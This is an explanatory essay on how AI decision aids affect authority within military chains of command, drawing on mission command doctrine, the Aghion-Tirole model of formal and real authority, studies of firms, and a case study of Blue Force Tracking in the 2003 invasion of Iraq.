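# How AI decision aids shift authority between junior and senior commanders

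## Mission command and the meaning of authority

A military decision aid is software that sorts information, predicts events or recommends actions, and leaves a person to approve what happens next. Digital maps and live drone video came into wide use in the early 2000s, and armies now add AI that proposes targets and plans. Most Western armies teach mission command, an approach in which a superior states the purpose of an operation and subordinates choose the method. Decision aids can conflict with this approach because software that shows a junior commander more of the battle usually shows the same thing to senior officers, who can then try to run the battle themselves.

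A captain commanding an infantry company might have software on a tablet that marks a parked truck as a probable rocket launcher, with 85 percent confidence. The software recommends a strike and names an artillery battery in range. Under current orders, the captain may approve the strike if the staff expects no civilian deaths, but the truck may drive off in four minutes. The general who commands the division, twenty kilometres back, can see the same truck on the same map.

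The captain holds the right to decide whatever the screen shows, but those four minutes can still go several ways. The general may call and order the strike, or forbid it. The general may say nothing, and the captain, knowing the general is watching, may wait for a hint. Or the captain may approve the strike because the recommendation looks official and time is short. In that case, whoever decided that 85 percent was enough to trigger a recommendation has largely made the decision, possibly months earlier in an office. The captain may also strike on better intelligence than any company commander had a generation ago, when such material mostly stayed at higher headquarters, and in that case the software has moved control down the chain of command.

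Such scenes are close to real ones. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) describe an imagined advance in the Indo-Pacific in 2028, led by an infantry company with autonomous ground vehicles in every platoon. By July 2026, a captain in the US 4th Infantry Division was already coordinating a company through the Army's new command software at an exercise in California, as a photograph published by DefenseScoop shows.

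### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Formal authority is the right, under rules or orders, to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right. Economists have modeled how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. Military usage tends to combine the two. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines authority as "the right and power to judge, act, or command". In the case of the captain with the truck, different people may hold the right and the power.

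The manual separates official authority, which comes with rank and position, from personal authority, which an officer earns through skill, reputation and example. Real authority differs from both. A general whom nobody respects can still take over a strike by radio, and a software engineer with no rank can set the score at which a decision aid recommends a truck as a target.

Responsibility is the duty to see that a task comes out right. Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear its disciplinary, legal or career consequences. Australian doctrine separates these ideas more clearly than American doctrine does. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian account of command, in which responsibility, authority and accountability are things a commander has, while deciding and leading are things a commander does.

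The central American rule is that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Under ADP 6-0, subordinates are accountable to their commanders for how they use delegated authority, yet commanders remain "solely responsible and accountable" for what their subordinates do. The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the subordinates' own accountability. The most sensible reading is that each person answers to the next commander up. The captain answers to the battalion commander, who answers to the brigade commander for everything the battalion does, including the captain's strike. (When a superior also becomes criminally liable is a separate legal matter.) On that reading, the person who chose the 85 percent answers to nobody for this strike unless he or she is in the same chain of command.

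### The chain of command

Each commander in an army answers to one superior, and that line is the chain of command. A level in it is an echelon. The US Army's main echelons look roughly like this, though sizes vary a good deal:

| Echelon | Usual commander | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Captain | 100 to 200 soldiers |
| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | 500 to 1,000 |
| Brigade | Colonel | 3,000 to 5,000 |
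| Division | Major general | 10,000 to 16,000 |
| Corps | Lieutenant general | Two or more divisions |

Commanders at battalion level and above have a staff of specialists in areas such as intelligence, operations and supply. Staff officers advise the commander and may decide some things in the commander's name, but only the commander has the authority to command.

The general in the example is three levels above the captain. Under ADP 6-0, a commander's purpose should fit within that of the commander two levels up, so the captain should know well what the brigade's colonel wants. The captain normally learns what the general wants through orders from the colonel and the battalion commander. A map that all four share lets the general bypass those two officers.

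The division has also grown in importance, and the U.S. Army's guidance *How the Army Fights* (October 2026) confirms it as the principal tactical echelon. The foreword adds that constant observation and deadlier weapons "compress decision time", so the captain has less time to ask permission and to check whether the software is right about the truck.

### From Prussia to the current manual

*Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre that draws on German scholarship, traces mission command to a Prussian Cabinet Order of December 1858. In it, the Prince Regent told generals to resist "premature intervention by superiors", partly because meddling spoiled the training of junior officers and their pleasure in the service. The usual history, which the U.S. Army repeats in ADP 6-0, starts with Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806 (misdated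 to 1809 in ADP 6-0) and the reforms that followed. According to the article, the practice did not follow directly from those reforms.

Technology then strengthened the case for letting junior officers act independently. Breech-loading rifles inflicted such heavy losses on dense columns that troops spread out, and in the wars of 1864 to 1871 junior officers often acted before orders reached them, sometimes correcting their superiors' mistakes. A conservative camp, the "normal-tacticians", replied that a modern infantry attack was too complicated for everyone to improvise, and wanted binding drills. The field manual of 1888 favored independence, but the dispute continued into the next century. The Germans came to call the independent approach *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

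Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, gave the classic argument against interference. He argued that a commander who constantly intervenes does other people's work, ruins their effectiveness, and takes on more tasks than one person can carry out. The advantage the commander expects from intervening is "largely illusory". This argument is as much about attention as about information, so a better view of the battlefield doesn't answer it, but software that takes over much of the commander's workload might.

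Between the world wars, German officers argued over whether radio had removed the need for subordinates to act independently. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* reports the historian Marco Sigg's study of three German divisions in the Second World War, which found relatively little Auftragstaktik at the lower tactical levels. Sigg attributed this to better communications and to senior commanders' habit of leading from the front. Higher up, generals used the doctrine freely, often to go well beyond their orders. Three divisions are a small sample, but radio seems to have centralized part of the Wehrmacht's command by 1945, even though armies still hold it up as the model of delegated command.

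The English term "mission command" entered US Army manuals in the early 2000s, according to Voss (2019), in *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*. The Army then applied it too broadly. According to Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, it meant a philosophy, a staff function and the supporting computer systems. The 2019 edition of ADP 6-0, apparently still the latest, brought back "command and control" as the general term and kept "mission command" for the Army's approach to it, which "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation".

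NATO, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand say they follow the same approach, but their lists of principles differ. In Hepworth and colleagues' comparison, all five national armies list commander's intent, but only the American, Australian and Canadian armies list initiative.

China and Russia have more centralized command traditions. In the Soviet practice that Russia inherited, senior headquarters plan in detail, calculating force ratios and rates of advance, and companies and battalions carry out rehearsed drills. Generals have much more room for initiative than captains do. The Chinese army pairs commanders with political officers and makes major decisions through Communist Party committees, which limits any single officer's freedom to depart from a plan. Chinese military writers complain of the "five incapables": officers who cannot judge a situation, grasp a superior's intent,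 make a decision, deploy troops or handle surprises. The same software would probably affect such armies differently, because their company commanders have less freedom to lose.

### The seven principles

ADP 6-0 bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commanders should delegate authority in proportion to their trust in a subordinate's abilities. Shared understanding means that everyone understands the situation and the purpose, even if they reach different solutions. It fades unless people keep talking.

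Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, meant to let subordinates act without further orders when the plan fails. Commanders write it themselves and deliver it in person when they can. It should not be much longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two echelons down can remember it. Mission orders apply the same idea to individual tasks by stating the result but not the method. Risk acceptance means, among other things, that commanders support subordinates who make good-faith mistakes, at least in training.

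Decision aids disturb disciplined initiative more than any other principle of mission command. Under this principle, the manual requires a subordinate to act when orders no longer fit the situation, after weighing whether the action serves the commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. The subordinate first tries to reach the commander if time permits, but goes ahead if the link is down or the opportunity is fleeting. In case of doubt, the manual's guidance is to act.

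That rule makes most sense where radios fail and messages are slow. With a live map and a clear line to headquarters, a captain very often has time to call, so following the rule faithfully means asking more, even if the wording of the doctrine stays the same.

### What commanders may hand down

The Army tells commanders to give subordinates as much freedom as acceptable risk permits, and to keep adjusting it. ADP 6-0 lists what should influence how much they give: the enemy, the need to synchronize units, limits imposed by higher headquarters, risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, the rules of engagement, and the unit's cohesion, training, trust and shared understanding. Breaching an obstacle, landing troops by helicopter and crossing a river call for tight control, while a pursuit calls for loose control.

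The German campaign of May 1940 contained both kinds of situation within days of each other. During the approach march through the Ardennes, General von Kleist blamed traffic jams on junior leaders' independent decisions and threatened offenders with death if matters got worse. At the Meuse, the same army expected constant initiative from its junior leaders.

Two of the listed factors, legal ambiguity and the rules of engagement, apply directly to strikes near civilians, so a general who reserves approval of those strikes is acting within mission command. A superior micromanages by making decisions that doctrine or orders have left to a subordinate, which is why the captain's written approval right matters so much in the example.

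Commanders may delegate authority to deputies, subordinate commanders and staff members. This authority can cover a technical field, an area of ground or a kind of action, and it can be temporary or standing. Commanders must keep responsibility and any decisions they have identified as theirs alone. ADP 6-0 gives no fixed list of these decisions, so the limits of a captain's authority to strike must come from orders and rules of engagement. ADP 6-0 also does not provide for delegating command to software, and it describes command as depending on "actions only human beings can perform".

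### Practice, and the case for flexive command

Senior officers admit that the Army does not always follow this doctrine. "We preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it," General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, said in remarks that Voss reported in 2019. General Stephen Townsend, who headed the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". These admissions are credible because both generals were promoting the doctrine, but they don't measure how often superiors interfere.

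Explanations vary. In an article that War Room quotes, Townsend and two colleagues blamed bureaucracy in peacetime garrisons, which has little to do with battlefield software. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) puts more weight on technology, arguing that better awareness at higher levels and a taste for technical efficiency both push the Army towards control. Lythgoe, in *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (2020), thinks commanders overcontrol because they distrust subordinates or fear risk, and adds that technology has led headquarters to demand enormous amounts of information, which junior commanders must keep supplying.

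The Army treats the effect of AI on mission command as unsettled. In *Mission Command*, a research question, the Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) asks how commanders can use AI "while still enabling mission command". Officers disagree in the papers collected under it. Captain Stephanie Albanese warned in 2025 that senior commanders who have the same information as their subordinates may see little need to delegate. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argued the same year that a shared picture of the situation lets subordinates operate more independently. Both officers make arguments but do not test how commanders behave.

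All of this assumes that delegation is the right default, which Hill and Niemi (2017) reject in *The Trouble with Mission Command*. They argue that history doesn't favour delegation as such, because the Macedonian phalanx, the Roman maniple and the drilled musketeers of Gustavus Adolphus all won by centralising control. The theoretical case for delegation holds that war forces constant adaptation, that fast decisions win, and that distant commanders know too little. Hill and Niemi accept the need to adapt, but they argue that speed helps only when the decision is good, and that sensors have made facts easy to obtain at every level. Understanding, the ability to tell why something is happening and what to do about it, remains scarce.

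They propose "flexive command", which gives each decision to the person who understands it best and can still act in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Senior commanders should have more control when strategic risk is high, problems are hard, lessons are hard-won or operations are few. Control should move to junior commanders when decisions must be fast, units need to adapt, communications are poor, many operations run at once, or important local information never enters the communications system. The captain's four minutes therefore favour leaving the decision with the captain, though a hospital beside the truck would be a reason to give it to the general.

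The weak point is that somebody has to judge who understands best, and in an army the senior officer usually does. Hill and Niemi partly recognize this. They joke about "O3" (omnipresence, omniscience and omnipotence) and describe a growing perception among senior commanders that they have it. A general looking at a sharp image of a truck can't tell from it what a farmer told the captain that morning, and the captain may not know what the general knows about a ceasefire due at noon.

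Israeli experience supports at least part of their case. Lythgoe writes that Israel's brigades fought the 1956 Suez campaign almost independently, with mixed results and frequent friendly fire. For the 1967 war, the army restored coordination at higher levels and did far better. The comparison is loose, since much else had changed in eleven years, but it counts against delegating as much as possible in every situation. The 2019 manual partly allows for this with its phrase "appropriate to the situation", but it still starts from a preference for delegation, unlike flexive command.

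### Kinds of decision aid

An aid can *show* the truck on a map. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a purely descriptive system like this can still count as AI, and that it influences decisions the way any information does. Its effect depends largely on who receives which information. Most shared maps are meant to give everyone the same picture, but Matei and Reed's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (2025) treats unequal information between levels of command as a pillar of mission command. It proposes using AI to condense field data on its way up and send short guidance down.

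An aid can also *predict* (the truck will probably leave within four minutes), *recommend* (strike it with this battery), or *act on approval* (the captain taps once and the software sends the fire order). Many products do all of these on one screen. A weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention falls outside the definition because nobody approves the individual strike.

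The more an aid does, the more other people have already decided before the captain looks at the screen. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarizes an argument by Elise Annett and James Giordano, who call military AI systems "epistemic actors" that determine which data are valuable and present commanders with options. The phrase overstates the software's role, since people chose its criteria, but the underlying point is sound because a commander cannot approve or reject an option that never appears. Researchers at INSS, the US Institute for National Strategic Studies, want legal and policy limits built into a model's objectives, interface and escalation thresholds. That may well make the limits more reliable, but it also gives some real authority to whoever configures them.

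At an Army symposium in May 2026 a speaker offered the standard reassurance, which Goodrich (2026), in *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*, reports: AI "is not designed to replace the commander" but to assist. That leaves open which commander it assists, and at whose expense. Five questions help to find out in any particular case:

1. Who sees the picture?
2. What does the aid recommend, and to whom?
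3. Who sets its limits?
4. Who may approve the action?
5. Who had to answer for the result?

Orders usually record who has formal authority, which is the right to approve a decision. Real authority is harder to trace because it depends on the combination of the picture commanders see, the recommendation they receive and the limits they work within, and armies seldom publish the thresholds in their software.

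## How better information changes who decides

The general's right to overrule the captain can stay the same for years while their view of the battlefield improves. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models mathematically how real authority moves in such a case. Aghion and Tirole had boards and managers in mind, or thesis advisers and students, but the model needs only a superior who holds formal authority and a subordinate who looks for something worth doing. The captain with the truck has a written right to approve some strikes, but the general can withdraw it with one call, so formal authority, in the model's sense, stays with the general.

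### The model

The two people face at least three possible projects, which at first all look alike. The general and the captain, for example, might strike the truck, send a drone for a closer look, or leave it alone. The superior's favorite project is worth *B* to the superior, and the subordinate's favorite is worth *b* to the subordinate. The superior gets only a fraction α of *B* from the subordinate's favorite, and the subordinate gets only a fraction β of *b* from the superior's. The closer their aims, the closer these fractions are to 1.

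Both then investigate. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Otherwise they learn nothing. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase costs more than the last. The subordinate then makes a recommendation, and one of three things happens:

- The superior is informed (probability *E*) and picks the superior's own favorite, whatever the subordinate recommends.
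- Only the subordinate is informed (probability (1 − *E*)*e*). The superior follows the recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate now has real authority without formal authority.
- Neither is informed (probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*)), and nothing happens, because some of the projects would do serious harm.

The subordinate's expected payoff, where *g*(*e*) is the cost of effort, is therefore

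*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*).

The first term does not contain *e* because the subordinate's investigation doesn't affect the decision when the superior already knows the answer. The subordinate keeps investigating only until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*)*b*, which shrinks as *E* rises. A captain who expects the general to decide anyway therefore has less reason to send someone to look behind the truck.

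The superior's effort follows a similar rule, (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*), where *g*′(*E*) is the added burden of a little more effort. Superiors investigate more when the stakes are high, when they trust the subordinate's aims less, and when the subordinate investigates less. So if a captain investigates less, the general investigates more, which leads the captain to investigate even less.

The effect of closer watching depends on what the senior commander is looking for. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what misconduct looks like and closer watching improves behavior. A general who watches a screen for breaches of the rules of engagement is monitoring in that sense. If the general uses the same screen to look for the best target, the captain shows less initiative.

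### What keeps authority with the subordinate

Overload is the first protection on Aghion and Tirole's list. A superior with many subordinates can't study each one's problem, and so approves much of their work without checking it. They show that the best-run organization always gives the superior slightly too many subordinates. The last one added takes up more attention than his or her work is worth, but the overload convinces the others that their work will count. They note that nobody would believe a superior who merely promised to pay less attention. Generals have dozens of companies under them and are overloaded by design, but software that picks out the few companies worth watching would weaken this protection.

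Urgency also shifts authority toward the subordinate. A superior who starts to investigate only when a proposal arrives must weigh the chance of finding something better against the harm from delay. The sooner the proposal will expire, the sooner the superior stops looking and approves it. With enough trust, the superior approves it without investigating. A four-minute limit should therefore shift authority toward the captain, unless the general was already watching the truck before the captain called.

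A superior who will deal with many subordinates may also gain by choosing to overrule them only on important matters, even when the superior knows better, because a reputation for restraint keeps subordinates trying. This is the closest the model comes to mission command. Such restraint depends on patience and repeated dealings, and commanders who change posts every few years have little time to build the reputation.

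Good performance measures help too, since a subordinate whose rewards depend on results needs less watching. Having several superiors can increase or reduce a subordinate's authority, because the subordinate may play them off against each other, or each may use a veto. A map shared by battalion, brigade and division gives the captain three possible overseers.

Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can intervene, but doing so has drawbacks. Mission command is closer to this than to full delegation. A superior who intervenes loses time, has to work with poor radio links and faces the embarrassment of ignoring doctrine. A live map with a clear voice channel reduces the first two problems, so the same written delegation gives the captain less protection from intervention.

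Subordinates sometimes protect themselves by keeping quiet. In the model, a subordinate volunteers information that helps the superior investigate only if β is greater than *e*, so well-informed subordinates whose aims differ from the superior's prefer to say little. A terminal that automatically reports a unit's position takes away part of that choice.

### A worked example

Let the subordinate's benefit *b* be 1 and the burden of effort be *e*²/2. The burden then rises at rate *e* as effort increases, so the subordinate chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. Suppose the general has a 20 percent chance of knowing what to do about the truck, and a shared map raises that chance to 70 percent. The last two rows of the table add aids for the captain.

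| Situation | Superior informed, and decides (*E*) | Subordinate informed (*e*) | Subordinate decides | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared map | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Shared map | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Shared map, and an aid that halves the captain's cost | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| The same, with a default worth half of *b* | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 (the default decides) |

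With the shared map, the captain's share of decisions falls from 64 percent to 9 percent, even though the orders have not changed. The chance that at least one of them is informed also falls, from 0.84 to 0.79, because the captain puts less effort into becoming informed, and this loss outweighs the general's gain.

That second result depends on the value of *E*. In this example the chance that someone is informed is 1 − *E*(1 − *E*), which falls to a low of 0.75 when *E* is one half and rises above 0.84 again once *E* exceeds 0.8. A general who sees nearly everything therefore leaves the army better informed than before. The army is worse off when the general sees enough to discourage the captain but too little to make up for what the captain would have learned. Aghion and Tirole likewise conclude that a very well-informed superior should keep authority, since the subordinate's initiative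 then matters little. This gives Hill and Niemi's flexive command some support, at least where the senior officer's knowledge is as good as it seems.

If the captain now gets an aid that halves the cost of finding things out, to *e*²/4, the captain chooses *e* = 2(1 − *E*) when *E* is at least one half, and always finds the answer when *E* is lower. At *E* = 0.7 the captain's share doubles to 0.18, and the chance that someone is informed rises to 0.88. That chance is higher than it was without any software, but the captain still decides far less often. For the captain to keep the original 64 percent, the general's chance of being informed would have to be at most 0.36. At *E* = 0.5 the captain would always know the answer and would use it half the time.

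### When nobody knows and the software has a default

The model can be extended to decision aids, though Aghion and Tirole did not do this. In their version, nothing happens when neither side is informed. An aid can change that by attaching a default to the truck, such as a proposed strike when confidence exceeds 85 percent. Suppose that both officers always let the default stand when they know nothing more. Whoever configured the aid then decides in the 12 percent of cases where neither officer is informed. The captain and the general keep their shares, and the default replaces inaction in the remaining cases.

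The default also weakens the captain's reason to investigate. If the default is worth *d* to the captain, finding a better answer gains only *b* − *d*, and effort falls until its marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)(*b* − *d*). If the default is worth half of *b*, the captain's effort drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The captain then decides 9 percent of the time, as often as without the aid, and the configurer decides 21 percent of the time.

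Aghion and Tirole mention a related effect in a footnote. A subordinate who holds delegated authority and has a safe fallback may investigate less. They answer that the superior can forbid a bad fallback in advance or keep a veto. A general can likewise forbid or veto a software default, but only if someone explains what the software proposes and when. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for designing workplaces around AI, cites similar research in which a superior who wants subordinates to use their judgment may refuse to delegate to an AI system even when it is more accurate than the subordinates.

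The extension assumes that people accept the default, and only evidence about real users can show whether they do. It also treats the configurer as one person. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) divides control over commercial AI models among three groups. The vendor trains the model toward chosen values, the organization that buys it writes the standing instructions and designs the workflow, and the user asks the questions. The organization can't undo the vendor's choices, so a manager may be accountable for a decision whose options an outside company has narrowed.

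Park tested this on Meta's Llama and on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 20 management dilemmas with two options each. After alignment training, the stage that teaches a model its vendor's values, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to do so. The commercial models were at least as rigid. Park left out organizations that run a model on their own machines and control its training. An army might do this, which could reduce the vendor's share of military authority.

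### Testing the model on people

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned the model into a game for 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. A superior and a subordinate faced 36 cards, 35 of them face down. One face-down card was best for the superior and another for the subordinate. The face-up card paid both a little, and the rest paid nothing. Each player could buy a chance of seeing all the cards, and the subordinate then recommended a card.

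Informed superiors always chose the option they preferred, and uninformed ones followed the recommendation in 94 percent of cases, much as the model predicts. But between 30 and 50 percent of subordinates, depending on the version of the game, made no effort, even though a little effort had little downside and was nearly always worthwhile. The worked example may therefore understate how far a captain's effort would fall.

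Superiors could also hand over control before anyone investigated. In two versions of the experiment, the theory predicts that they always would, because the subordinate's favorite card paid the superior almost as well as the superior's own favorite. They did so in only 36 and 43 percent of cases, even though those who did earned 30 and 45 percent more on average. Superiors who had handed over control and then been overruled were less likely to do it again. Commanding a division is very different from playing a game for about 35 dollars, but the result makes it harder to assume that generals will delegate whenever it would help.

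### Information technology and communication technology in firms

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior and subordinate want different things. The economist Luis Garicano explains hierarchy without any conflict of interest. In his theory, junior staff learn to handle common problems and pass rare ones up to someone who knows more. They keep learning until mastering one more kind of problem would take as much time and effort as asking about it whenever it arises. They learn less and decide less if asking becomes easier, and the reverse happens if learning becomes easier.

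*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses ambassadors and nurses to illustrate how technology changes who decides. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because asking home took too long, and easier communication reduced them to spokespeople. But nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because information has become easier to get.

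To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues combined two sources on 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. One was a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers. It asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. The other was a commercial database of the technology each firm used between 2000 and 2006. The study, which *Management Science* published in its final form in 2014, separates two technologies that earlier research usually lumped together:

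- Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a firm's orders, stocks, production and finances into one live system. Firms that had it throughout scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on plant managers' autonomy than firms without it.
- Intranets, measured by the private data lines that connect a firm's sites, went with autonomy 0.19 standard deviations lower.

Both estimates are modest but statistically significant at the 5 percent level, after allowing for firm size, industry, country and education. Increasing ERP use from 34 to about 54 percent would raise autonomy by 0.04 standard deviations, which Bloom and colleagues compare to the effect of a 38 percent increase in the share of staff with degrees.

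The evidence on factory workers is thinner. Design and manufacturing software made workers about 10 percentage points more likely to set their own pace and tasks, in a sample where fewer than 8 percent of firms allowed it. Very few firms had the software, though, and intranets had no statistically significant effect on workers.

Firms that already trusted their plant managers may have been the ones that bought ERP, so Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP vendor has its headquarters, to find differences in adoption that had little to do with trust. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of data lines. The effects kept the same direction, but the estimates grew roughly tenfold for ERP and fifteenfold for intranets. The ERP estimate came from only 161 firms, and the intranet estimate was significant only at the 10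 percent level, so the direction of the effects is more believable than these sizes.

The ERP result fits poorly with a simple reading of Aghion and Tirole. ERP informs headquarters as well as the plant, and Bloom and colleagues point out that, under theories based on conflicting interests, both technologies should centralize decisions. But in the worked example, a tool can decentralize them if it helps the subordinate a great deal and the superior only a little. ERP may have done this, because headquarters had many plants to follow and each plant manager had only one.

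### Three directions for military aids

Real authority is likely to move up to senior officers when an aid mainly makes it easier for them to see what is happening and call their subordinates. Tracking terminals and live drone video resemble intranets in this respect. The effect should be strongest when senior officers have little else to watch and a mistake would have serious consequences.

Authority should move down to the captain when an aid answers questions that used to go to a higher staff, such as which battery is in range or how many civilians live nearby, and when orders let the captain act on the answers. *From Automation to Augmentation* argues that giving every worker expert knowledge flattens a hierarchy only if the right to decide moves as well. It also raises the question of whether the output goes to the person doing the task or to a supervisor. Urgency and overload both favor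 letting the captain decide, so the same aid could centralize command during a quiet week of patrols and decentralize it during a major battle.

Authority should also move **to those who configure the aid** when recommendations arrive faster than either commander can check them. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) extends Garicano's theory to AI systems that make mistakes, and finds that these mistakes create new work in checking answers and passing doubtful ones up. If the captain has the time and skill to do that work, he or she gains authority. If doubtful cases go to the division, the general gains it, and if nobody does the work, it goes to whoever set the aid's threshold. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) similarly argues that AI's effect on authority in companies depends on who can evaluate its output, recognize exceptions and bear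 responsibility.

### Where firms mislead

Unlike a factory, an army faces an enemy who can jam its data links and plant decoys, making reliable information hard to get when the army most depends on it. A captain who is used to asking before deciding may then have to decide alone, with little recent practice.

The decisions also differ. Plant managers in the survey were hiring people and launching products over weeks or months, using software that organized data but did not recommend targets. Headquarters could tolerate their occasional mistakes. A general who may lose a career over one strike on a hospital has a much stronger reason to intervene, and an army has no profit figure that a superior could use to judge a captain's results.

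Captains' effort may fall less than the example suggests. In the model, subordinates investigate only because they might get their way. Captains also investigate because their soldiers could die if they don't, and they still have that reason when the general is certain to decide. However, the students who gave up entirely are a reason to doubt that effort would hold up better among captains.

Aghion and Tirole model a hierarchy with only two levels and leave longer ones to later research. Their model therefore can't show whether a general with a shared map takes authority from the captain or from the battalion and brigade commanders between them.

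## Blue Force Tracking in the 2003 invasion of Iraq

When American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, company commanders and the generals above them could see the same digital map of friendly units. Blue Force Tracking supplied the map through a network of satellite terminals in vehicles and headquarters ("blue" is military shorthand for friendly forces). The system did not recommend targets or approve strikes, so it could shift authority only by changing what each commander could see. This makes it the closest real case to the shared map in the worked example.

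### How the system worked

Each terminal combined a GPS receiver, a small computer and a satellite link. It sent out its position every five minutes, or whenever the vehicle had moved 800 meters, according to the Office of Force Transformation's *A Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). A satellite hub combined the positions and sent them all back to every terminal. Routine radio reports had come every one to two hours. Crews could also type messages, draw boundaries and routes on the map for others to see, and study satellite images of the ground ahead.

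The positions also went to the Global Command and Control System, which displayed a common operating picture at higher headquarters. Staff there could therefore see a company's position on screens that its captain did not see.

The terminals ran software called Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below (FBCB2). The Army had first given it to the 4th Infantry Division, where ground radios carried the data, but that division reached Iraq only much later. The 3rd Infantry Division, which made the western advance on Baghdad, had no such network. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the Army lacked the money and time to install the radio version in that division, so it used satellites instead.

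The Army raised production of Blue Force Tracking terminals because Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the coalition's land forces, said he "wanted to know where Land Component units were". It had started with 216 satellite terminals in the region and movie-theater-sized screens at a base in Kuwait, and it had about 900 terminals by the invasion.

The resulting picture was more useful to generals than to captains. The 3rd Infantry Division had about 150 terminals, so a symbol on the map usually marked the middle of a battalion or company. That was enough for a general to follow a division, but a captain couldn't use it to find a missing platoon. According to the consultants' case study, the picture was good enough for the highest headquarters but too sparse to help much at the lower tactical levels. It also included almost no reliable information about the enemy, so a general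 could see that a company had stopped but not why.

### American and British fielding

Britain leased 47 terminals for some 34,000 troops, largely because its defense secretary had promised the troops a way to tell friend from foe. More than half went to the 7th Armoured Brigade, which put them in the vehicles of companies and squadrons (the armored equivalent of companies). The other two brigades had them only at the level of the battlegroup (a battalion-sized mix of infantry and tanks) and above. Some units received theirs five days before the invasion.

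| | US 3rd Infantry Division | British 1st Armoured Division |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals | About 150 | 47 |
| Lowest level with a terminal | Company, throughout the division | Company in one brigade, battlegroup in two |
| Training | Short, but with a briefing for company commanders | As little as an hour or two, often for junior signals staff |
| Text messages | Main way of sending short orders during the offensive | Only in emergencies |
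| Distances | Units spread over as much as 200 km | About 70 km |
| Average share of improvement credited to tracking | 58 percent | 12 percent |

Interviewers asked officers what percentage of the improvement from all the new equipment came from the tracking system. An answer of 58 percent means that the system contributed more than all the other new equipment combined, not that the unit fought 58 percent better.

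The consultants attribute the gap to the number of terminals, the training, firmer direction from American commanders and the distances involved. Distance looks especially important. British radios worked well over short ranges, and a British commando brigade that had two satellite voice channels found its terminals redundant. The Americans advanced beyond the range of their radios, and some units had to rely on the terminals for days at a time to stay in touch.

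### Network-centric warfare and self-synchronization

The Pentagon already had a theory of why such maps should help, best known from the book *Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 2000). Alberts, Garstka and Stein argue, in a definition quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*, that linking sensors, decision makers and shooters creates shared awareness, which brings faster command, a higher tempo and "a degree of self-synchronization". Self-synchronization means that units coordinate from a shared picture and a common purpose, without waiting for a superior to direct each move.

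This is close to disciplined initiative, and Costanza, a US Army major, argued in the monograph *Self-Synchronization, the Future Joint Force* that existing doctrine already supported the basic ideas. The network adds a view of neighbouring units. British radio nets followed the chain of command, so a company commander could hear the battlegroup's net but had no link to companies in the next battlegroup. Arranging anything with them meant going up through one headquarters and down through another. With a terminal in each company, the two commanders could see each other's positions.

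The theory's weakness is that it doesn't specify who will use the shared awareness. A general who watches every unit and sends out new orders within minutes has also achieved "increased speed of command", so an army could meet nearly all of the definition while centralizing authority. Alberts and his colleagues insisted that the theory was about "human and organizational behavior", in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army War College's *Network Centric Warfare*. But the research that followed measured information much more carefully than behavior.

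### The US-UK case study

The Office of Force Transformation had adopted network-centric warfare as the guiding idea for modernizing the American forces. It paid for several studies of how the idea worked in practice. For the US-UK study, PA Consulting Group held about 50 interviews with help from Britain's Ministry of Defence. The scores came from the 29 interviews that followed a fixed questionnaire, 21 with British personnel and 8 with Americans.

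The consultants had no control group, because every British brigade had at least a few terminals and the three brigades did very different jobs. They asked people to compare the war with their own unit's earlier exercises, such as those in Poland. Any differences people reported could also reflect other differences between Poland and Iraq, or other new equipment. The 3rd Infantry Division, for example, had just received about 50 satellite radios, which carried its command net.

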